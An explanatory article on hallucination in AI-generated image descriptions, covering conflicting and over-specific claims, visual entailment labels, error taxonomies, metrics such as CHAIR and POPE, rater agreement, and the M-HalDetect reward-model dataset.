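# Hallucination in image descriptions: conflicting and over-specific claims, and how human raters and reward models detect them

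## What conflicting and over-specific claims are

A vision-language model is a computer program that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. People often use one to describe a photograph, in anything from a single sentence (a caption) to several paragraphs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists other uses, including answering questions about a picture and finding pictures that match a text. The descriptions are fluent, but some of their claims are false of the image or more detailed than the image can support. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. The word is a loose metaphor, and it once had a favourable sense in computer vision. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces that sense to work on sharpening pictures of faces, where the aim was to invent plausible detail.

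A claim is the smallest statement in a description that someone can check against the image. A conflicting claim is one that the image shows to be false. An over-specific claim gives more detail than the image can confirm or rule out, so it may be true. Researchers disagree on whether over-specific claims are errors, so a published hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which kinds of claims were counted.

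### How a model writes about an image

Many open models combine an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA, released in 2023, is a simple example. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The first LLaVA used 224 × 224 pixel pictures and 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. The connector, a single matrix of learned weights in that model, converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's question as one sequence. The companies behind the large commercial systems have not published their designs, which are probably similar.

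The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For an image x, a question q and a description made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole description is

P(y | x, q) = P(y₁ | x, q) × P(y₂ | x, q, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, q, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

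Every factor is conditioned on the image x, the question and the words so far, but the formula doesn't require any factor to depend on x. After "a brown dog sleeps on a grey", the word "sofa" is likely even without the image. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the model uses the image either, because it raises the probability of each successive word in a human-written example. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) made the same point about programs that summarise news articles, whose training objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source.

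In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues took questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, removed the pictures, and put the questions to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions like those evaluators often add, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this "mirage" from hallucination, in which the model is given a real image and adds details that are not in it. Still, the result shows that a model can produce a detailed, confident description without an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) builds on the same comparison, running each question with and without the picture and using the two answers to judge whether the first drew on the picture. This is a proxy, since the answer alone does not reveal whether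 the model used the picture.

### The dog on the sofa

Suppose a photo shows a brown dog asleep on a grey sofa beside a lamp. A model writes that a brown dog sleeps on a grey sofa, a cat sits beside it, the dog is a three-year-old rescue, it is late afternoon, and the room feels peaceful.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is brown | Supported | Visible |
| The dog is asleep on the sofa | Supported | Visible |
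| The sofa is grey | Supported | Visible |
| A cat sits beside the dog | Conflicting | The space beside the dog is in view and holds no cat |
| The dog is three years old | Over-specific | The photo shows an adult dog, of no exact age |
| The dog is a rescue | Over-specific | Nothing in the photo bears on where the dog came from |
| It is late afternoon | Over-specific | The light would fit several times of day |
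| The room feels peaceful | Not checkable | A matter of taste |
| (The lamp) | Omission | Visible, but missing from the description |

Seven of these claims are checkable. The description's error rate is 1 in 7 (14%) if only conflicting claims count as errors, and 4 in 7 (57%) if over-specific claims count too.

Both definitions are in current use. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues told their raters, who judge descriptions against images, to mark any text that is "inaccurate, or more specific than it should be". Those raters would mark four errors here. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write long descriptions, counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, so it would count one. *SAVAA* (2026) would also count one, because its automatic judge looks for objects that are clearly absent and attributes that are provably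 wrong. Mickus and colleagues also used a narrower definition than the one they gave their raters when they pre-sorted their data with a language model, whose instructions define a hallucination as information that contradicts the image.

The reasons for using the narrow definition, which counts only conflicting claims as hallucinations, are mostly practical. If a description mentions a cat on a cushion, a rater can see that the cushion is empty. To decide that a photo *cannot* establish a dog's age, the rater has to consider everything the photo might reveal. Some over-specific claims will also be true. The argument for the broad definition, which includes over-specific claims, is that readers often have only the description and cannot tell a lucky guess from an observation. The dog may be three, but a model that wrote "three" without evidence would have been just as likely to write it about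 a five-year-old dog.

Error rates also depend on how a study divides descriptions into claims and how it treats omissions. The table counts "three-year-old rescue" as two claims, but a rater who counted it as one would get 1 in 6 and 3 in 6. Mickus and colleagues exclude omissions because they are measuring correctness rather than completeness, while *ClaimDiff-RL* counts them separately. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, include the omission of key details in what they call caption hallucination. Counting omissions separately is more useful, because a model can lower its error rate by writing less.

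### Contradiction, neutral, intrinsic, extrinsic

The distinction is older than vision-language models. Researchers in textual entailment study whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their sample answers were, in that order, that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The second answer adds an age and a purpose that aren't in the original caption, much as "three-year-old rescue" adds unsupported details.

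Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, put an image in the premise's place. For an image i and a sentence h, with ⊨ meaning "gives enough evidence to conclude", they define three labels:

- entailment: i ⊨ h
- contradiction: i ⊨ ¬h
- neutral: i ⊭ h and i ⊭ ¬h

Supported claims correspond to entailments, conflicting claims to contradictions, and over-specific claims to neutral statements. The last match is slightly inexact, because neutral also includes statements that no photo could confirm or refute, such as "the room feels peaceful".

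The neutral label has been a problem from the start. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers re-judge a tenth of the pairs, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Xie and colleagues then built their dataset by replacing each caption with its photo and keeping the old labels, which left many of the neutral labels wrong. Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *e-SNLI-VE*, checked 150 of the neutral examples and found about 31% mislabelled. They then had workers look at the photos and relabel all the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets. About 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) cites a figure of 39% wrong neutral labels for the same sets, close to the 38% that changed in the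 relabelling.

A photo holds more information than its caption, so the same claim can be neutral given the caption but contradict the photo. One pair from 2015 has the caption "An older and younger man smiling" and the hypothesis that two men are laughing at cats playing on the floor. The hypothesis is neutral given the caption, which neither supports it nor rules it out. If a photo showed the whole floor and it was bare, the hypothesis would be a contradiction. Whether a claim is over-specific therefore depends on the evidence it is checked against, and anyone who checks a description against a human-written reference description instead of the image will misclassify many claims.

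Another pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, comes from research on summarisation. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. They apply both terms to a picture of a chest of drawers. Describing a mirror on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, since the top is visible and bare, while describing letters inside the drawers is an extrinsic one. On this reading, intrinsic hallucinations correspond to conflicting claims and extrinsic hallucinations to over-specific claims.

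These categories match the definitions of Maynez and colleagues, whose study Ji and colleagues build on, less closely. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that is not there. The cat on the sofa would be intrinsic for Ji and colleagues because the photo rules it out, but extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues because it comes from outside the photo. "Extrinsic" is therefore a risky synonym for "over-specific", since it can also cover conflicting claims.

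Maynez and colleagues measured how often unsupported additions are true. Trained annotators judged summaries of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators per summary. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. Some additions were true, and Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept these. For example, one program correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article did not mention. The percentages describe news summarisers from 2020 and earlier, so they do not transfer to pictures, but they give little support to the idea that unsupported detail is mostly correct background knowledge.

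### What a claim is about

The verdict on a claim (supported, conflicting, or over-specific) is separate from its content type, which is what the claim is about. A claim about an object can be conflicting, as the cat is, or over-specific, as a ball hidden under the sofa would be. The same is true of claims about attributes. "The dog is black" is conflicting, and "the dog is three years old" is over-specific.

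The usual scheme has three types. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Hal-Eval*, define them strictly:

- An object error describes something that is not in the image, whether by mislabelling a thing that is there or by adding one.
- An attribute error gets an existing object right but its colour, size, shape or position wrong.
- A relation error misstates how two or more existing objects stand to each other, such as a person riding a bicycle when they are standing next to it.

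They add a fourth type, the event error, in which a description invents an object and a story about it, such as a kangaroo that hops near some zebras, apparently foraging. GPT-4 sorted the errors in two models' descriptions of 5,000 photos by comparing them with reference descriptions. The share of event errors rose clearly in descriptions longer than 20 tokens. Because the sorting relied on GPT-4 and reference descriptions, this trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

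Studies classify the same error differently. Wrongly saying that a cup is on a table is a relation error for Jiang and colleagues and in *HalLoc* (2025), which labels errors word by word and adds a type for the scene as a whole. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the same mistake is an attribute error, of a spatial subtype. Calling a cat a dog is an object error in *Hal-Eval* and an attribute error in the 2026 scheme. Mickus and colleagues use five labels that separate invention from misdescription. Comparing "attribute error rates" across such studies is close to meaningless. Most of these definitions also refer to things that are absent or incorrect, so they have no obvious category for claims that the image cannot settle, such as a dog's age.

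Rawte and colleagues proposed a finer scheme, with eight types and three grades of severity. They took images from a decade of *New York Times* posts on Twitter and used captions generated by models such as Kosmos-2, MiniGPT-v2 and Sphinx. The last column of the table shows how the verdicts defined above apply to their examples.

| Type | Severity | Example | Verdict from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
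| Contextual guessing | Alarming | A building where there is none | Conflicting |
| Identity incongruity | Alarming | Sam Altman named as Sergey Brin | Conflicting, to a rater who knows the faces |
| Geographic erratum | Alarming | Cliffs in Newfoundland placed in Brittany | Over-specific |
| Visual illusion | Mild | A skateboarder described as a surfer | Conflicting |
| Gender anomaly | Mild | A man in a red dress described as a woman | Depends on the picture |
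| VLM as classifier | Mild | A giraffe, a tiger and a monkey listed in a collage without them | Conflicting |
| Wrong reading | Low | "GIRL" on a sonogram read as "julian" | Conflicting |
| Numeric discrepancy | Low | Five people where there are more | Conflicting |

A photo of cliffs and sea rarely shows which side of the Atlantic they are on, so placing them in Brittany is over-specific when judged from the photo alone. The annotators could know that Brittany was wrong because they also had the newspaper's text. Contextual guesses can also be over-specific. The building in the example conflicts with the picture, but a guess that the person outside is waiting for a colleague would only go beyond what the picture shows. The four annotators, all student interns, agreed well (0.82 on whether a caption contained a hallucination, 0.78 on its type), though they could assign only one type per sentence.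 The severity grades are harder to defend because they depend on the type of hallucination and not on its consequences. A misread dose on a medicine bottle would rank below a misplaced coastline.

Errors can also be sorted by cause, although different causes could produce the same error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a shift from listing mismatches between text and image to asking whether the model misperceived the image or its prior knowledge overrode what the image showed.

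### Hard cases

The first difficulty is how to treat hedges such as "it looks like" or "possibly". Mickus and colleagues write that expressions of uncertainty are desirable and do not count as hallucinations. But they instruct raters to leave only the hedge itself unmarked and to judge the claim it qualifies. Raters following these instructions would still mark "rescue" in "the dog is possibly a rescue", whereas they would mark nothing if a hallucination had to be a claim stated as fact. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats a hedge as an error when the image supports a definite claim, because a model in training could otherwise avoid errors by hedging everything.

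Some claims are plausible inferences from what the image shows. Mickus and colleagues accept "this is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but count "this is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the image shows a generic tropical beach. Calling a man a teacher is acceptable if he is standing before a class of students, but otherwise it is too specific. No sharp line separates acceptable inferences from over-specific claims. Even calling a dog "asleep" is an inference from its closed eyes and slack posture, and it might only be resting.

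A description can also add outside knowledge that is true but that the image cannot verify. For example, a model might correctly identify a dog as a dachshund and add that dachshunds were bred to hunt badgers. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness errors, which conflict with the image, from factuality errors, which conflict with established knowledge. The claim about badgers conflicts with neither, but Mickus and colleagues told their raters that new facts the image cannot verify should generally count as hallucinations, so under their rule it would be an error.

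Some things are in the picture but nearly impossible to see. Do and colleagues give the example of a crowd with an American flag far in the background. A rater who spots the flag will call the claim supported, and one who misses it may call it neutral or even contradicted. They also list emotions read from faces, matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and vague quantities such as "crowded". Three of the researchers independently labelled 100 random examples. All three agreed on 54, two agreed on 45, and all three differed on one. After the relabelling, they checked 150 examples again and disputed 18. They attributed 12 of those to ambiguity and only 6 to workers' mistakes, so more careful raters would still have left most of the disagreement.

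### Reward models, agreement and AUROC

A reward model learns from raters' judgments to score outputs. Given the dog photo and two descriptions, it might score the one that mentions the cat 0.2 and the one that doesn't 0.9, and the software would keep the second. The same scores can train the captioner, the model that writes the descriptions, by making high-scoring descriptions more likely. A detector is similar, but it judges whether a single sentence or phrase fits the image. Both learn whatever definition of hallucination their raters applied. If the raters marked only conflicting claims, the captioner isn't penalized for over-specific ones like "three-year-old rescue."

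Agreement is how often raters give the same judgment, usually corrected for chance. The common formula is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where "expected" is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 claims, each accepts 90, and they give the same judgment on 90. Two people who accepted 90% of claims at random would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the corrected figure is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Mickus and colleagues use a variant to measure agreement on whether a text contains any hallucination. It sets expected agreement at 0.5 regardless of how often raters accept claims, and would give 0.80 for the same data. Two agreement scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula. When raters mark stretches of text, agreement is the length both marked divided by the length at least one marked. If one marks "a cat" and another marks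 "a cat sits beside it", they share 5 of 20 characters, so their agreement is 0.25.

AUROC, a measure of how well a detector works, is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct sentence higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. If two correct sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 75%. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so if one sentence in twenty is wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 90% can still flag several correct sentences for every error it catches.

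## 2015 to 2022: counting errors in one-sentence captions

Captioning models of the 2010s learned by imitating captions that people had written, and some of those captions included details that the photo didn't show. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) showed this for Flickr30K, a popular training set of more than 30,000 photos with five captions each from paid online workers. Researchers had assumed that the workers described only what they could see.

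One photo shows a blond young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other indoors. Only one of its five captions is limited to those details. Others add that a boss is scolding her, or that a manager is discussing an employee's job performance. Van Miltenburg called such additions unwarranted inferences, used the phrase "overly specific description" for them, and sorted them into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. In other captions, workers wrote that people sitting in a gym were watching a game and that a man in a workshop was a graphics designer.

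Three of the five workers described the pair in the photo as boss and employee. A guess made by only one worker has little effect on training, but if most of them make it, the model learns to write it because nothing in the training text distinguishes it from an observation. Van Miltenburg found such guesses by browsing a subset of the photos and did not count the captions that contained them, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

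Van Miltenburg noted in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) that the workers had instructions not to speculate, but blamed the task itself, because it is hard to avoid filling in the gaps when describing a photo without any context. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, also found unwarranted inferences throughout Dutch and German captions. Workers writing in English, Dutch and German all called the woman in one photo a grandmother.

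### Checking a model's captions by hand

Van Miltenburg and Elliott (2017), in *Room for improvement in automatic image description*, trained a typical model of the time on Flickr30K and used it to caption 1,014 photos. An annotator judged whether each caption was congruent with its photo, meaning free of errors, even if dull or incomplete. In a second task, the annotator imagined the closest valid caption and ticked everything that would have to change. The form listed 20 types of error in four groups: people (age, gender, clothing), the subject of the sentence, its object, and general matters such as activity, position and number. The annotator marked captions beyond repair as "generally unrelated".

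The annotator rejected 812 captions (80%) and marked 1,265 errors in them. The most common label was "generally unrelated" (264), followed by the colour of clothing (195), the activity (168), the type of clothing (104) and gender (98). Only 93 errors (7%) had one of the four labels for a person or thing that was not in the image, though the captions labelled "generally unrelated" presumably contained more such errors.

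A second annotator judged 100 of the captions and gave the same verdict on 91, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.67. Agreement on the type of error was much lower. Each annotator found only about 55% of the types that the other had marked, so the 80% figure is more reliable than the breakdown by error type. If a caption describes a woman in a black shirt and a red skirt as "a woman in a red shirt", for example, the mistake could be the colour or the garment.

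None of the 20 types was meant for claims that can't be checked against the photo. An annotator who saw "manager" in a caption had to accept it or put it under "other". Van Miltenburg and Elliott also noticed that the accurate captions were much more general than the ones people write, so they were accurate partly because they were vague.

### FOIL: one wrong word

Checking captions by hand is slow, and annotators can disagree about where an error lies. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, avoided these problems by inserting the errors themselves. They started from COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 photos with at least five human captions each and labels for common objects. In a correct caption, they replaced one noun with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle". The original word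 had to appear in more than one of the photo's captions, and the new word could not be among the photo's object labels. From the wrong captions for a photo, they kept the one to which a captioning model gave the highest probability. This produced 297,268 pairs of correct and wrong captions.

"FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption" (2017) tests models on three tasks, which are judging whether a caption is correct, finding the wrong word, and replacing it. The best model on the first task accepted 92% of the correct captions but rejected only 36% of the wrong ones. A model given no image rejected 25% of the wrong ones. Given a wrong caption, the best model found the wrong word 34% of the time, against 16% by chance. On the third task, two question-answering models chose the right replacement less than 5% of the time, and a captioning model did so 22% of the time. By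 majority vote, three human raters rejected 95% of the wrong captions and found the wrong word in 97% of those.

Some of the errors planted in FOIL's captions weren't actually wrong. All three raters accepted a caption in which a cat lies next to "an opened keyboard", where the original word was "laptop", because a laptop has a keyboard. The larger limitation is that FOIL covers only conflicting claims about objects, and researchers chose those claims, so it can't show how often models make such mistakes in their own captions.

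### CHAIR: counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured exactly that. Their metric is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and it has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = (mentions of objects that are not in the image) / (all mentions of objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions that mention at least one object not in the image) / (all captions)

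The calculation needs no human rater once the photos have labels. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map them to 80 COCO object classes, so "player" becomes "person". A special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares these classes with the objects known to be in the photo from COCO's object labels and the photo's human captions. With either source alone, it counted too many objects as invented. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and human captions leave out many objects that COCO labels.

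In the description of the dog on the sofa, the program would find a dog, a couch and a cat. The cat is in neither source, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 (counting the dog once) and CHAIRₛ for this description is 1/1. CHAIR misses all three over-specific claims because an age, a rescue and a time of day are not objects. It would also miss a wrong colour for the sofa, or an invented second lamp, since lamps are not among the 80 classes.

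The synonym list causes CHAIR to miss another sort of over-specific claim. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* that the list maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog" so that a model isn't penalised for writing "dog" when the human captions have "puppy". This also means that a model can guess any breed without penalty. However, CHAIR treats every object missing from its sources as invented, so a ball that might be hidden under the sofa counts the same as a cat that is visibly absent.

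Rohrbach and colleagues found an invented object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for the standard COCO test photos, depending on the model. For nearly every model, the most common invented object was a dining table. On photos with combinations of objects absent from the training data, the rate for one strong model, TopDown, rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

CIDEr, then a leading metric, scores a caption by how closely its wording matches human captions of the same photo. "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" (2018) reported that models with better CIDEr scores generally invented fewer objects, but that training a model directly to raise its CIDEr score often made it invent more.

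| Model | CIDEr, ordinary training | CHAIRₛ, ordinary training | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIRₛ, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five models, while the rate of invented objects rose for three, stayed level for one and fell slightly for one. For individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26 in the three models tested. Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models that had first been trained on millions of image–text pairs. About 10% of these models' captions still contained an invented object. Training on CIDEr increased the rate most on photos of unfamiliar objects, where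 one model's rate rose from 21.2% to 32.1% even as its CIDEr score improved. However, the strongest model they tested invented slightly fewer objects on ordinary COCO photos after this training.

### Why overlap with human captions is a poor test

CIDEr and the older metric BLEU compare a caption's words with those of reference captions, and neither uses the image. Suppose the only reference caption for the dog photo is "a dog sleeping on a couch", and the score is the share of a caption's words that appear in it. "A cat sleeping on a couch" matches on five of six words and scores 83%. "A brown dachshund sleeping on a grey sofa" may be correct, but it matches on only four of eight words and scores 50%. Real metrics use several references and sequences of words, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare words, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples,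 a woman is talking on a phone. A caption that placed her on a non-existent bench got a CIDEr score of 0.87, while one that didn't mention a bench got 0.54.

In *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions* (2023), Kornblith, Li and colleagues adjusted a model to favour captions that single out the particular image. "Car" became "station wagon" and "birds" became "crested cranes". At a moderate setting, the CIDEr score fell from 126.1 to 78.6, but a separate program given only the caption could pick out the right photo 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%. This improvement shows that the captions were more distinctive, but not that every added detail was true.

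The references are also a small sample of the correct captions someone could write. For *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022), raters checked whether captions of other COCO photos also fitted a given photo. The photo's own captions made up only about a fifth of those the raters accepted. Where the references contain guesses, an overlap metric rewards a model for making the same guesses. For example, a caption about a manager and an employee would score well on van Miltenburg's photo.

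### Rating forms with no room for doubt

Human raters could have caught what these metrics missed, but the rating forms used at the time gave them little chance to report it. Shekhar and colleagues had raters choose between "correct" and "wrong". Rohrbach and colleagues asked three workers per photo to score captions from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), so a single score combined accuracy, style and completeness. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with those scores only from 0.28 to 0.32.

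Chun and colleagues had 970 workers judge 43,200 pairs of images and captions by choosing one of four answers: "100% YES", "Partially YES, but", "Mostly NO, because" and "100% NO". They left out "Not Sure" because they feared workers would choose it for every question. In the first round, anyone who picked a middle answer had to explain what was wrong. The most common complaint (47%) was that the caption described the main things incorrectly, and another 30% of complaints were about things that did not appear in the image. Workers then reported which detail was incorrect, most often quantity (25%) or colour (20%). The researchers found these explanations less useful than they had hoped and dropped them from the second round.

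More than half of the answers fell in the two middle categories, so raters wanted something between yes and no. But a rater who read "a three-year-old dog" in a caption could only mark the age as incorrect, say the caption described something absent, or accept it. The form had no option for "this can't be determined from the photo," which is a firm judgment about the evidence, unlike "I am not sure," which may come from a careless worker. Researchers working on visual entailment already had such an option, the neutral label.

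### What came after CHAIR

Most successors to CHAIR try to avoid being limited to its list of 80 objects. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract object phrases from a caption, then compares their meanings with objects from the human captions and from an object-detection program. It doesn't penalize an object that the caption hedges, as in "possibly a Frisbee", whereas CHAIR's word matching would count it. On a test set of captions with errors marked by experts, ALOHa located the error 20.3% of the time and CHAIR 6.7%. Both figures are low partly because the set includes wrong verbs and relations. CHAIR did far better than ALOHa (79% against 40%) on FOIL, whose planted words come from COCO's own list. ALOHa did better (45% against 14%) when the researchers planted errors in captions of photos with a wider range of objects.

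ALOHa also penalises "purple shirt" if the references mention only a white one, so it counts some attribute errors. A correct detail can still lower the score if no reference mentions it. *OVFact* (2025) adds that ALOHa favours short captions and that a model can improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects at all. It also describes THRONE, which uses language models to read free-form text but keeps a fixed list of objects. AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with detailed object labels, reports a CHAIR score and the share of labelled objects that a description covers. POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a cat in the image, instead of scoring descriptions. No single metric has become standard, according to *From Pixels to Prompts*.

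CHAIR is still widely used. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) treats it and AMBER as the two standard benchmarks, and *SARGO* (2026) reports CHAIR scores for much newer models, including Qwen3-VL. Researchers also use CHAIR to label the errors on which they test detectors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this, but had to filter out "orange" because the word matching often counted the colour as the fruit. Detectors tested this way get no credit for catching an over-specific age or occupation.

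The usual test now is to request detailed descriptions of 500 COCO photos, and the results look much worse than in 2018. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) found an invented object in 47.8% of descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Much of the difference is due to length, because longer descriptions mention more objects. About 13% of the object mentions were invented, close to the rate for the worst models of 2018. If errors were independent, that rate would give a caption with one object a 13% chance of containing an invented object and a description with five objects a 50% chance.

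Their correction method lowered the 47.8% to 40.0%. A model can get a lower CHAIR score just by writing less, so Jana and colleagues also report recall, the share of the objects in the photo that the description mentions. Recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) keeps the original object list and synonyms, but reports average length and F1 alongside the two CHAIR scores. F1 combines recall with the share of object mentions that are correct.

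## 2023: raters mark errors phrase by phrase, and a reward model learns from the marks

By 2023, developers were training vision-language models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP to follow written instructions. These models wrote whole paragraphs when asked to describe a photo in detail. One InstructBLIP description of a snowboarder mentions a snow suit, several trees and two other people, one on each side, who appear to be watching from a distance. CHAIR would miss most of the possible errors in this description. For example, if the two onlookers aren't in the photo, CHAIR finds no error, because the photo does contain a person, the snowboarder, and CHAIR doesn't count people.

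Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, estimated that about 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated. They hired people to mark the errors phrase by phrase, then trained a reward model on the marks. Another group that year asked models questions instead of reading their descriptions.

### POPE: asking instead of reading

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and for half of them the right answer is no. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes three ways of choosing the absent objects. The random questions use any absent object, and the popular ones use objects that are common in the dataset. The adversarial ones use objects that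 often appear alongside something in the photo, to test whether a model infers an object's presence from the things around it. For the dog on the sofa, the three absent objects might be a giraffe, a car and a remote control.

The full benchmark has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). It takes 500 images from each of three datasets and asks six questions per image under each of the three methods. POPE reports accuracy, F1, and how often the model answers yes. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always says yes has 50% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 of 67% can look respectable, but its yes-rate of 100% shows that it gives the same answer to every question.

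POPE's questions are easy to score, but the scoring method can change the result. An evaluator can search the model's text for "yes" or "no", or compare the probabilities of particular tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* could not verify which method produced any of the published results it surveyed. The larger limitation is that answering a question is a different task from writing a description. A model may correctly deny that there is a cat when asked, and still mention one when it describes the image. POPE also asks only about objects, so it can't detect an error like "three-year-old rescue".

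### M-HalDetect: four labels for a phrase

The dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built, M-HalDetect, starts from 4,000 COCO photos. For each photo they had InstructBLIP write four descriptions, sampling at random so that the four would differ, which gave 16,000 in all. They set aside the descriptions of 800 photos for testing. Ten raters did the marking, after a training course in which they had to label at least 85% of the examples correctly. They could give any stretch of text one of four labels:

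- Accurate: the objects exist, and their descriptions and relations fit the image.
- Inaccurate: an object doesn't exist, its description is wrong, or an interpretation of the image is implausible.
- Analysis: interpretation of, or complex reasoning about, the scene or an object.
- Unsure: a last resort when none of the other labels seems right.

A sentence could carry several labels. If a description named the right object but got its size wrong, raters could mark only the size as inaccurate. This suited the data, because sentences with errors tended to be wrong either throughout or in just a few words.

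To measure agreement, two of the researchers labelled the descriptions of 10 photos. They gave the same label to 83.0% of the words, and the researchers and the hired raters agreed on 81.1%. These figures are not corrected for chance, and they are somewhat inflated because any word a rater left unmarked counted as accurate. Most disagreements were between "accurate" and "analysis" or between "accurate" and "inaccurate". Some arose because raters marked different amounts of text. If one attribute was wrong, one rater would mark only the attribute and another would mark the whole phrase.

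### Where the over-specific claims went

M-HalDetect covers far more than invented objects, but its labels handle over-specific claims badly. Raters label an interpretation "inaccurate" when it is implausible, not when the image merely fails to support it. Most good guesses would therefore pass as "analysis", including the boss and employee that Flickr30K's caption writers saw in a photo of two people indoors.

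In the earlier description of the dog, the brown dog, the grey sofa and the sleeping count as accurate, and the cat counts as inaccurate. "It is late afternoon" and "the room feels peaceful" both count as analysis, although the time of day is a matter of fact and the mood is not. A rater could justify marking "three-year-old" and "rescue" as "inaccurate", "analysis" or "unsure".

The choice matters because Gunjal and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the number of inaccurate words divided by all words outside the analysis segments. If we count claims instead of words for simplicity, the dog's description has a rate of 1 in 4 when the age and the rescue are labeled analysis, and 3 in 6 when they are labeled inaccurate. The rate therefore leaves out any plausible invention that raters label as analysis. The analysis category puts harmless remarks about mood together with unsupported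 statements of fact, though a separate label lets researchers find this commentary later and decide how to treat it.

### How the reward model works

The reward model is a modified InstructBLIP. Between InstructBLIP's image encoder and its language model is a component called a QFormer, which picks out visual information relevant to the instruction. Gunjal and colleagues replaced InstructBLIP's final layer, which scores every possible next token, with a small classification layer that outputs a probability for each label. They kept the trained weights in the rest of the model, so the reward model started with what InstructBLIP had learned about images and language.

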